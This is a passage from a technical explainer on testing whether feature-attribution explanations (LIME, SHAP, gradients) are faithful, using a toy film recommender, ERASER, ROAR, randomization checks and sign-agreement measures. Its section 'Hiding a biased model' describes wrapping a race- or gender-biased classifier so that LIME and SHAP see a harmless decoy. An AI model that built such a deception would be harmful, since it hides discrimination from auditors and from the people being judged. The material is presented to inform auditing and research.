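| Insert x1, x3, x4, x2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Insert x3, x1, x4, x2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2.25 |

Deletion favours the ranking that starts with x3, and insertion favours the one that starts with x1. Both results are correct, because removing x3 from the full set of inputs lowers the model's output the most, while adding x3 to an empty set has no effect on it.

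*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a similar pattern for images, where sharply focused maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It argues for deletion because the first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it. That is a fair reason to trust the early part of a deletion curve, but it doesn't make deletion a test of sufficiency.

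### Prediction gaps

Tables of numbers, such as loan applications, have no obvious equivalent of a deleted word. Nobody has an empty income. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, therefore leave the top k inputs alone, add a little random noise to all the others, and measure how far the predicted probability moves. If it moves a lot, the explanation has missed something important. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a public toolkit for testing explanations, pairs this measure with its mirror image:

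- PGI, the prediction gap on important features = average of |m(x) − m(x with noise in the top k inputs)|
- PGU, the prediction gap on unimportant features = average of |m(x) − m(x with noise in the other inputs)|

A more faithful explanation has a higher PGI and a lower PGU. Both measures use the absolute change in the score, so an input counts as important whether it pushed the score up or down. With zeros in place of noise, naming x2 for film A gives a PGI of 1, whereas comprehensiveness was −1.

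The switch from removal to noise matters more than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases from a home-equity credit data set to test explanations of a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. "Gradient" here means the rate at which that probability changes when an input changes slightly.

| Explanation | PGI (high is good) | PGU (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
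| Random numbers | 0.039 | 0.098 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Gradient | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 |

SHAP scores barely better than random numbers, while Agarwal and colleagues count plain gradients and LIME among the most faithful methods. In a weighted sum, both the gradient and the effect of a given amount of noise are proportional to an input's weight. SHAP multiplies the weight by the distance between the applicant's value and the baseline. If an applicant's debt is exactly average, SHAP correctly assigns debt no part of the difference between this applicant's score and the average score, even though noise in the debt figure would still move the score. The table therefore shows that SHAP is a poor guide to which inputs the model is sensitive to, but not whether SHAP describes their contributions correctly.

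### When either of two inputs would do

Removing one input at a time can give badly wrong answers. Suppose an engineer rewrites the recommender so that h equals 1 when it is late *or* the last session was cut short. The viewer with all four inputs at 1 still scores 4. Setting only x3 to 0 doesn't change the score, because x4 keeps h at 1, and setting only x4 to 0 doesn't change it either, because x3 keeps h at 1. By the removal test, neither input mattered, though together they supplied 3 of the 4 points.

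This kind of redundancy is normal in text. If a film review calls the acting "superb" and the script "wonderful", a model will probably still classify it as positive when either word is removed. An explanation that names only "superb" would then have very good sufficiency but almost no comprehensiveness. Attribution methods seem to differ in which of these two measures they do well on. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) finds that some methods for language models pick out compact evidence that is sufficient by itself, while others gather broader evidence that scores better on comprehensiveness.

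In the original recommender, by contrast, removing x3 and x4 separately overstates their combined contribution, because each gets credit for all 3 points that they supplied together.

### Removing groups

One response is to remove inputs in groups. Setting x3 and x4 to 0 together lowers the output by 3 in both versions of the recommender, which is the right total. But the number of groups to try grows as fast as it does for exact Shapley values. A group can also include inputs that the model doesn't use. If the recommender had a fifth input that it ignored, removing {x3, x4, x5} would also lower the output by 3.

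Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, deal with passengers by looking for minimal sufficient sets, which are sets that reliably produce the outcome and contain no smaller set that does. They define the two probabilities over a whole population of cases:

- PS = share of cases with the named inputs that have the outcome
- PN = share of cases with the outcome that have the named inputs

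Suppose the service uses its original formula and shows film A to anyone whose score is at least 2. Of the 16 possible viewers, 7 qualify. All 4 viewers with x3 and x4 both at 1 qualify, so the pair has a PS of 1. Of the 8 viewers with x3 at 1, only 5 qualify, and the same is true for x4, so the pair is a minimal sufficient set. Its PN is 4/7, because the other 3 qualifying viewers don't have both inputs at 1. They qualify because they watch space films and don't watch slow dramas.

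For the viewer with all inputs at 1, removing x3 and x4 lowers the score to 1, below the threshold, so the pair was necessary in that viewer's case. A viewer who asks "why me?" needs this result from the removal test. The PN of 4/7 instead measures how much of the recommender's behaviour the pair covers, which is what an auditor needs when asking when the service shows film A.

### Averaging over subsets

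The other common reply is to use Shapley values, which still give each input one number but test its removal with many different sets of other inputs present. Watson and colleagues point out that v(S) in the Shapley formula measures the sufficiency of S, since it is the score when only the inputs in S keep their real values. An input's Shapley value is then the average amount by which adding it improves a set's sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues show that the same number can be written entirely in terms of the drops in score that follow removals. The average includes adding the input to an empty set, which tests sufficiency, and adding it to all the others, which tests necessity.

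Averaging divides the credit fairly but doesn't show how the inputs combine. The table covers only the 3 points from h, for the version of the recommender that needs both inputs and the version where either is enough.

| Test | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost by removing x3 | 3 | 0 |
| Points lost by removing x3 and x4 | 3 | 3 |
| Points that x3 produces alone | 0 | 3 |
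| Shapley value of x3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the original recommender, x3 gets its 3 points only when it comes after x4, and in the rewritten one only when it comes before x4, so its average is 1.5 in both. But a viewer who wants to stop these recommendations would have to change one input in the original version and two in the rewritten one.

Balkır and colleagues also average, but they compute separate scores for a word's necessity and its sufficiency. For necessity, they replace random groups of words that include the word and average the change in the prediction, weighting a group of k words in proportion to 1/k. For sufficiency, they replace groups of other words and give more weight to cases where few original words remain. A language model writes the replacements, because leaving gaps would produce text unlike the classifier's normal input.

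Their weights, applied to x3 and x4 with 0 as the replacement, distinguish the two recommenders. When both inputs are needed, x3 has a necessity of 3 and a sufficiency of 0. When either is enough, removing x3 alone lowers the output by 0 and has a weight of 1, while removing both lowers it by 3 and has a weight of 1/2. The weighted average gives x3 a necessity of 1, and its sufficiency is 3. So x3 no longer looks irrelevant in the second version, and the two numbers together show whether the recommender needs both inputs or only one.

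### The first ERASER results

DeYoung and colleagues collected seven data sets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. They scored three ways of ranking words: attention weights, gradients and LIME. For comparison, they also used ten random rankings. Two of the data sets show the pattern. One contains film reviews averaging 774 words and word-pieces, and the other contains very short pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier was built on BERT, a language model from 2018. All numbers are averages over the five removal steps.

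| Ranking | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | Pairs: comprehensiveness | Pairs: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best in all four columns. For sentence pairs, attention weights were worse than random words at preserving the prediction (0.583 against 0.487 for random words), although on the reviews they matched the words that people had marked better than LIME did. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the classifiers are old. The random baseline is still useful, because without it a reader could not tell whether a comprehensiveness of 0.105 is good or bad.

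### Current language models against random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make the comparison with random words the score itself. They take the 20% of words and word-pieces that an explanation ranks highest, delete the rest of the text, and compute how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with only the top words − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

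In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 with only the explanation's words, "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no text. The two words therefore retain 0.22 of the 0.28 increase over no text, or 79%. The same calculation is then done for 50 random sets of two words. If the explanation's words retain more of the increase than 46 of these sets, the explanation's win rate is 92%. A method that picks words at random would have a win rate of about 50%. This is a test of sufficiency because it keeps the chosen words and removes the rest.

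Basu and Chakraborty ran it on seven open language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, using 500 examples from each of four English data sets. The table gives the average win rate across the seven models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Data set | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 57% (45–68) | 47% (41–56) |
| Long film reviews | 69% (44–95) | 65% (43–91) |
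| Sentence pairs | 73% (64–86) | 59% (30–97) |
| News topics | 56% (48–71) | 49% (39–61) |

Of the 56 combinations of model, data set and method, 18 had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful" and trace the problem to gradients that rank function words at the start of a sentence above the words that matter for the task. That label is too strong for the 9 combinations within five points of 50%, where "no better than random" would be more accurate. Results also vary widely between models. On sentence pairs, the gradient method has a win rate of 97% for one model and 30% for another, so a good result for one model is weak evidence that the method will work on another. The benchmark leaves out LIME and SHAP, and none of its models has more than 8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. The win rates also change, sometimes a lot,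 when other words replace the deleted ones.

A second experiment shows how raw scores can mislead without a random comparison. Basu and Chakraborty applied ERASER's raw scores and their own win rates to 120 combinations of model, task and measure, using ten leading language models and treating the steps of each model's written reasoning as the explanation. The two methods disagreed in 53 combinations, and in 49 of these the explanation passed on ERASER's score but failed on the win rate. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judging film reviews, the raw comprehensiveness was 0.86, where 0.5 counted as a pass, but the explanation beat random selections only 20% of the time, so removing almost anything from the input would have had about as much effect.

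## When the removal test itself misleads

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the other removal tests compare a model's score on a real case with its score on an altered one. This causes no problem for film A, because each of the 16 combinations of inputs describes a viewer who could exist, and the formula gives each one a sensible score. A neural network learns from examples, and its training doesn't ensure a sensible score for an input unlike any of them, which researchers call out-of-distribution. Deleting a word or blanking part of a picture can create such an input. The score may then change because the input is unusual, even if the model didn't rely on the missing part.

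### Crossword puzzles and stray words

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of a flatworm photograph that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had recognised correctly. The classifier then labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", and was wrong whether the missing patches were the most important, the least important or chosen at random. The black squares make the photograph look a bit like a crossword. Across many images with half the patches missing, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

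This can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50 and counted how often the prediction changed. They repeated this with the patches LIME ranked highest for a second ResNet-50 trained from different random weights, with those it ranked highest for a network of another design, and with random patches. All four selections changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish the model's own explanation from a random one. The problem also affects LIME's explanations themselves, since LIME blanks patches to compute its scores. Across eight fill colours, the top patches for one colour agreed with those for another hardly more often than random choices would.

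Cutting words out of a sentence causes the same problem, though the result looks less strange. For the "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the model receives only "gorgeous seductive" in the sufficiency test, which no reviewer would write. Hase, Xie and Bansal describe an extreme case in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a test "removes" the word by replacing it with a placeholder for a hidden word. Every comparison then depends on the model's score for the placeholder alone. The placeholder never occurred in the training data, so that score depends largely on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights.

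Most researchers state the objection as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) do in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, saying that when the score drops, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused it. Hase and colleagues think this isn't quite right, because for one particular trained model there is no ambiguity. The input changed and the output changed with it. They think the problem is that people take an explanation to describe what the model learned to treat as evidence, while the test result partly reflects the random seed and the training settings. Their version of the objection is better because they accept that a removal test measures something real about the model and dispute only that it measures reliance on the input.

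### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels, say 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

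The new network is trained on images with blanked pixels, so such images are no longer unfamiliar inputs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ResNet-50 classifies 76.68% of images correctly. With a random 90% of the pixels blanked, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained network still reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs.

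The table shows the accuracy of networks retrained after 90% of the pixels were removed. It covers the plain gradient, integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and guided backprop, which discards negative signals while tracing the gradient back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. The edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using the classifier.

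| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap (birds) | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

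Three popular methods did worse than random, partly because the experiment ranked pixels from most positive to most negative, so a pixel with a large negative number came last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the numbers first, which ranks pixels by magnitude alone, all three methods did slightly better than random.

ROAR tests a different model from the one that needed explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds up, the result is ambiguous, because the new network may have found the same information in the remaining pixels. For example, if criminal history were removed, a retrained version of Rudin's re-arrest model might rely on race instead, with little loss of accuracy. The ROAR result would then count against an explanation that correctly named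 criminal history. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework for comparing faithfulness tests because it intervenes on the model itself. ROAR also scores a method over a whole data set, so it can't show whether one applicant's explanation is right. It takes a lot of computation too, and the experiments of Hooker and colleagues required 2,700 training runs.

A later and more damaging criticism is that ROAR evidently favours explanations that mark solid blocks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs, neither of which used any information about a model. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle.

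Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from various explanation methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to reduce such distortions.

They also prove that an explanation with no information about the model can score better than a perfect one. In their example, each image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the correct label is the value of the first. Suppose a model relies on the first pixel in half of all cases and on the second in the other half, and a perfect explanation always names the pixel the model used. If ROAR sets the named pixel to 0 and retrains, the best achievable accuracy is 75%, because the first pixel is left intact half the time. An explanation that always names the first pixel, whatever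 the model does, lowers accuracy to 50% and so gets the better ROAR score.

This makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image, so some of their large lead may come from the shape of the region they remove. Tests on text have a related problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* argues that removal tests may penalise some methods unfairly because the amount of information lost depends on the method's scores, and it corrects for the expected loss. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the model still has to process damaged text.

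### Training with masked inputs

Hase and colleagues prefer to prepare the model for the removal test by training it on text with missing words. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six data sets, this lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points. It raised accuracy on text with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

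Masked training also changed the results of the faithfulness tests. Random search, one of the methods compared, tries many random selections of words and keeps the one that scores best. On the task of judging pairs of sentences, it found fragments that made an ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did, giving an average sufficiency of −1.5 points, where low is good. After masked training, the figure was 15.4. For LIME on a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 36 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that an ordinary model is easier to "explain" by these measures because it is easier to find fragments that push its confidence to 0 or 1. A very good score on such a model may therefore reflect its odd behaviour on fragments more than the quality of the explanation.

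Masked training avoids ROAR's main defect if the service deploys the model trained this way, because the model being tested is then the one that makes the decisions. An auditor who receives a finished model can't use this remedy, because retraining would produce a different model. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that masked training entirely removes the influence of the random seed.

A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out. Jain and colleagues found that such a network mostly kept its original answer when patches were missing, without any retraining. The removal test then worked as it should. Removing the patches that LIME ranked as most important changed the network's predictions faster than removing highly ranked patches did in other networks, and removing random patches changed few predictions. ResNet-50 cannot leave patches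 out, but retraining it on images with half the patches blacked out reduced the problem.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this remedy a requirement. It calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated family of valid interventions, and it counts masking as valid only if the model saw masked text in training. By that standard, methods that compute attributions by deleting words from an ordinary language model's input fail regardless of their scores. That may be too strict as a definition, given how well the vision transformer handled missing patches it had not trained on, but it rightly requires anyone proposing an attribution to show that the interventions behind it are valid.

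### Realistic replacements

Another option is to replace the removed part with something that could plausibly have been there. A language model can generate likely words for each gap, and the tester averages the classifier's predictions over them. When Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words, this method often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best alternative, although one would expect it to disrupt the classifier least. The best two methods were using the placeholder and stopping the network from attending to the removed words.

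Hase and colleagues read low accuracy as a sign that the altered text is unlike the model's training data, but this is doubtful for realistic replacements. If the gap in "the film was ___" is filled with "dreadful", the sentence is normal but expresses a different opinion, and a classifier that changes its answer is working properly. The low accuracy may therefore come from the new evidence that realistic replacements add, rather than from a mismatch with the training data. Either way, realistic replacements are a poor way to simulate a missing word, and they were too slow for Hase and colleagues to include in masked training.

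Realistic replacements cause another problem when inputs are correlated. Because they fit the remaining inputs, they carry information about those inputs, which is how the averaging version of SHAP credited seven inputs that a diabetes model ignored. A fixed baseline avoids that error but may describe a patient who could not exist.

### Scrambling the model's weights

The randomization check scrambles the model's weights and leaves the input intact. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues did this layer by layer, from the output down. The maps from the gradient and from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights whole regions, changed. Maps from guided backprop hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible, but the signs of the attribution values became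 unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

A second version of the check trains a network to memorise shuffled labels for its training images. Guided backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute part of this to the test images. If an image contains one digit on an empty background, a map may reasonably highlight the digit for both a trained and an untrained network. They built a task from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label. Guided backprop highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test. The evidence consists of example images, but a few are enough to refute the claim that guided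 backprop never responds to what a network has learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that an explanation should depend on the model but object to using randomization checks to rank methods. Pure noise gets an excellent score because two random maps are never alike. SSIM, a common similarity measure, includes the covariance of the two maps as a factor. That covariance is near zero for noise, so using SSIM favours methods with noisy maps, such as the plain gradient.

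They also show that a faithful map should stay partly the same when a model's weights are scrambled. If the weights change from 2, −1 and 3 to −4, 1 and 7, popularity still has no effect for Film A, so a faithful explanation should give it zero both times. Similarly, if the lower layers of an image network keep their weights, areas those layers ignore, such as a smooth lake, stay irrelevant however the upper layers change.

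Binder and colleagues point out that guided backprop fails the randomization check yet clearly beats the plain gradient when they cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. This conflict doesn't show which test is wrong, because the out-of-distribution objection applies to covering parts of an image, even though they used blurred patches to limit the problem.

Researchers still use the randomization check, with some changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and compares maps by the rank order of their pixels and the direction of their edges. The choice of similarity measure can determine whether a method passes. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces an attribution method and reports how similar its maps remain after randomizing the last three layers of a network. The maps were almost identical by rank order (1.00)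 and by edges (0.99). Only SSIM, the measure that Binder and colleagues discredited, showed a change, with values of about 0.45 to 0.56. Some similarity is legitimate when the lower layers are intact, but near-perfect similarity is harder to justify.

An explanation can change whenever the model changes and still point to the wrong inputs, so Sarpong and Commey treat passing the check as necessary but not sufficient.

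### Hiding a biased model

Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves differently on altered inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with classifiers that discriminated using only race or only gender. They wrapped each classifier in a program that first checked whether a case looked real or like one of the altered cases that LIME and SHAP generate. The program sent real cases to the biased classifier and altered cases to a harmless one that used a decoy input, such as a made-up feature unrelated to race.

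For one defendant, LIME had given race a coefficient of −0.42 and the decoy 0. After the change, it gave race 0 and the decoy 0.42, although race still determined the decision. The table shows how often the trick worked with one decoy. The last column is the share of real cases in which the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased classifier.

| Data | Biased classifier used | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decisions, SHAP version |
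|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 US communities | racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit, 1,000 applicants | gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased classifier in every case. SHAP was harder to fool, and hiding the bias from it meant changing up to a quarter of the decisions. With two decoys, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% on the COMPAS data and 71% on the communities data.

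A removal test would not reliably expose the fraud. If the test uses the same kind of altered case, the harmless classifier produces the output, and the decoy appears to drive it.

Combining explanation methods offers some protection. Slack and colleagues found that classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and *SHLIME* (2025), which repeated the COMPAS experiment, reports that some combinations of the two detected the hidden bias substantially better. But someone who knows which combination is used can try to fool it too. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that such deception remains possible even when the predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations. It also reports a proof that detecting the deception is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so no known method is efficient in every case.

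### Explanations from an interested party

A company may not need to cheat. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider situations where the provider and the recipient of an explanation want different things, such as a bank and an applicant it has refused. The bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest, and it has several legitimate choices that affect what the explanation will be:

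- **The method.** For one person in a data set on incomes, SHAP gave a large role to the first of 12 inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals put the ninth on top. In the German credit data, a single applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- **Its settings.** LIME's result depends on the width σ, for example.
- **The model.** On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of predictions. Their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.
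- **The reference data.** In a constructed example with two groups of people, comparing an applicant with everyone instead of only their own group moved almost all the credit from one input to the other.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason to check these choices against. An outside examiner can at least check whether an explanation is consistent with the model, but only if allowed to query it. They argue that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on independently chosen data.

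The experiment with hidden bias supports this advice. Sorting the COMPAS classifier's predictions for real defendants by race would have immediately revealed the discrimination, which LIME's explanations failed to show every time.

The conclusion that explanations become useless is less convincing. An applicant can't query the bank's model, and comparing approval rates won't reveal that the bank refused that applicant because of a debt they had already repaid. Regulators could also reduce the bank's freedom by prescribing the explanation method, its settings and the reference data. They would still have to let the bank choose its model, and Bordt and colleagues see no principled way for an examiner to object to the choice of one accurate model over another. They don't extend their criticism to settings where everyone wants the same thing. Engineers looking for faults in their own system,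 for example, have no reason to pick an explanation that hides one.

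## Getting the direction of an effect right

The line "You like slow dramas" names an input that the recommender used, but that input counted against film A. The prediction gaps would not reveal this error because they ignore signs. A viewer who believed the line might watch more slow dramas to get more films like this one. In lending, the same mistake can do more harm. A refused applicant who reads that their savings counted against them, when the savings helped, might spend the money before applying again.

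### Sign agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who use methods like LIME and SHAP. Nineteen said two methods disagree when they give an important input opposite signs. One had seen one method indicate that a past bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal, while another indicated that it worked against the refusal. All but one thought the sizes of the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable.

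The measures that Krishna and colleagues proposed therefore use the sizes only to pick out and order the most important inputs. One of these measures is sign agreement, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) writes out in full:

sign agreement = (number of inputs in the top k of both explanations with the same sign in both) / k

For film A, the Shapley values of x1 to x4 are 2, −1, 1.5 and 1.5. An explanation that presents all four inputs as reasons in the film's favour names every input correctly at k = 4, but its sign agreement with the Shapley values is 3/4 because it gives slow dramas (x2) the wrong sign. The stricter signed rank agreement also requires each input to hold the same position in both lists.

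An input that appears in only one of the lists lowers sign agreement just as a wrong sign does. Two explanations that share one of their top three inputs and give it the same direction score 1/3, although they never contradict each other. A low value therefore doesn't prove that either explanation has a direction wrong, and a high value doesn't prove that both are right, since two methods can make the same mistake. Sign agreement measures faithfulness only if separate evidence shows that one of the lists is correct, as it does for film A.

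### Three claims about direction

The statement "debt raised your risk score" could mean at least three things:

- Contribution: this applicant's debt made the score higher than it would have been at some baseline.
- Local effect: if this applicant borrowed a little more, the score would go up.
- General trend: across applicants, more debt means a higher score.

The distinction doesn't matter for slow dramas and film A, because the habit lowers the score by 1 for everyone who has it, including this viewer.

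When a formula is curved, one of the claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a lender calculates a risk score of 0.75x² − x, where x is the applicant's debt in tens of thousands of pounds. As debt increases, the score falls at first, perhaps because a small debt shows that someone can keep up repayments, and then rises once the debt becomes heavy.

| Debt | Score | Compared with no debt | If the debt grows slightly |
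|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | – | score falls |
| £5,000 | −0.31 | lower | score falls |
| £10,000 | −0.25 | lower | score rises |
| £20,000 | 1 | higher | score rises |

The applicant who owes £10,000 scores 0.25 lower than they would with no debt. But borrowing more would raise their score, because the slope of the curve at that point is 1.5x − 1 = 0.5. The score has no general trend, since it falls until the debt reaches about £6,700 and rises after that.

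A different baseline can flip the sign of a contribution. Owing £10,000 made this applicant's score 0.06 higher than owing £5,000 would have. A statement about a contribution is therefore incomplete without the baseline.

Two methods can therefore give opposite signs without either being wrong. For the applicant with £10,000 of debt, integrated gradients starting from no debt gives −0.25, while the plain gradient gives +0.5. Sign agreement would count this as a conflict, although the first number is the debt's contribution and the second is its local effect. The data scientist who saw opposite signs for a bankruptcy may have been comparing methods that measure different things.

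Researchers, too, can confuse a feature's general effect with its contribution to one prediction. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* states that a positive Shapley value means the feature "generally increases" the model's output, but a Shapley value describes a contribution to the prediction for one patient.

### What an attribution can't tell you about a change

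The applicant with £10,000 of debt probably wants to know what to do next. A second lender might use the score −0.25x. Both lenders' formulas give 0 for no debt and −0.25 for £10,000, so SHAP with a baseline of no debt gives the debt the same attribution, −0.25, for both. But if the applicant borrows another £2,000, the first lender's score rises to −0.12 and the second lender's falls to −0.30. The applicant couldn't tell from the attribution alone whether borrowing more would raise or lower their score.

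Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the case and its baseline score. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

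The two lenders show why completeness causes trouble. When a model has only one input, completeness fixes that input's attribution as the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, whatever the curve does in between or beyond. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because adding one-input curves together can produce such a model.

The theorem also requires the class of models to include some that behave one way close to the applicant and differently further away, so that the slope at £10,000 can change while the difference from the baseline stays the same. Straight lines are too rigid for this, because if a lender's formula were a straight line, an attribution of −0.25 for a debt above the baseline could only mean that more debt lowers the score. Neural networks easily meet the condition. The baseline also has to include values outside the small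 region around the applicant, as it does when the comparison is with no debt.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that an analyst who sees only the attributions has no guaranteed way to beat guessing at whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the score. Tossing a coin gives the right answer for 50% of the models where the score rises and 50% of those where it falls. Always answering "it rises" gives 100% and 0%. The two rates add up to 100% in both cases, and no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total across the whole class of models. The same limit applies to related tasks, such as finding a change that would get a refused applicant approved.

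This worst-case result leaves open whether SHAP's signs are a fair guide to local effects in the models that banks and hospitals train, many of which may be smoother than the theorem's worst cases. SHAP is still correct that the debt lowered the first lender's score compared with no debt, but it is a mistake to treat that as a prediction about borrowing more.

Evidence on how well such predictions work in practice is limited. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) asked two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to predict whether a model's output would be higher, lower or similar after a change to the inputs. They were right 53.3% of the time with a SHAP table and 57.9% when a written explanation was added, a difference that was not statistically significant. "Higher" was the correct answer in 28 of the 60 test cases, so always giving that answer would have scored 46.7%, the same as GPT-4o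 scored with the table alone. DeepSeek-R1 scored 60%, so part of the weak result may be due to the language models making the predictions rather than to SHAP. A related test on features inside a language model, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), found that SHAP was moderately good at ranking the features by importance but no use for predicting the direction of their effects.

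The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the plain gradient is not complete. For a small enough change, the gradient gives the right direction whenever the slope isn't zero, but it is less useful for larger changes. At £5,000 of debt the slope is −0.25, so slightly more debt would lower the score, yet a jump to £20,000 would raise it from −0.31 to 1.

### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. For the applicant with £10,000 of debt, one query to the first lender's model with the debt set to £12,000 shows how the extra debt would change the score. Checking the model's behaviour around a case for many inputs at once takes more queries, which could require a lot of computation for a large neural network.

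Queries can also establish a general trend if they cover enough people. Film A has only 16 possible viewers, who form 8 pairs that differ only in their taste for slow dramas. That taste lowers the score in all 8 pairs. In the 8 pairs that differ only in the hour, a late hour raises the score in 4 and leaves it unchanged in 4, so the claim "a late hour raises film A's score" is true for half the pairs and has the direction reversed for none.

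Small changes also keep the input close to a real case, so the model is less likely to react to the strangeness of the input, as the image classifier did with blacked-out squares. But a query shows only what the model would do with a different number on the form. If someone gets a better-paid job, they may also move house or take out a bigger loan, and then several inputs change together. Applicants usually can't run the queries themselves, so they depend on what the lender tells them.

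### Scoring a written explanation

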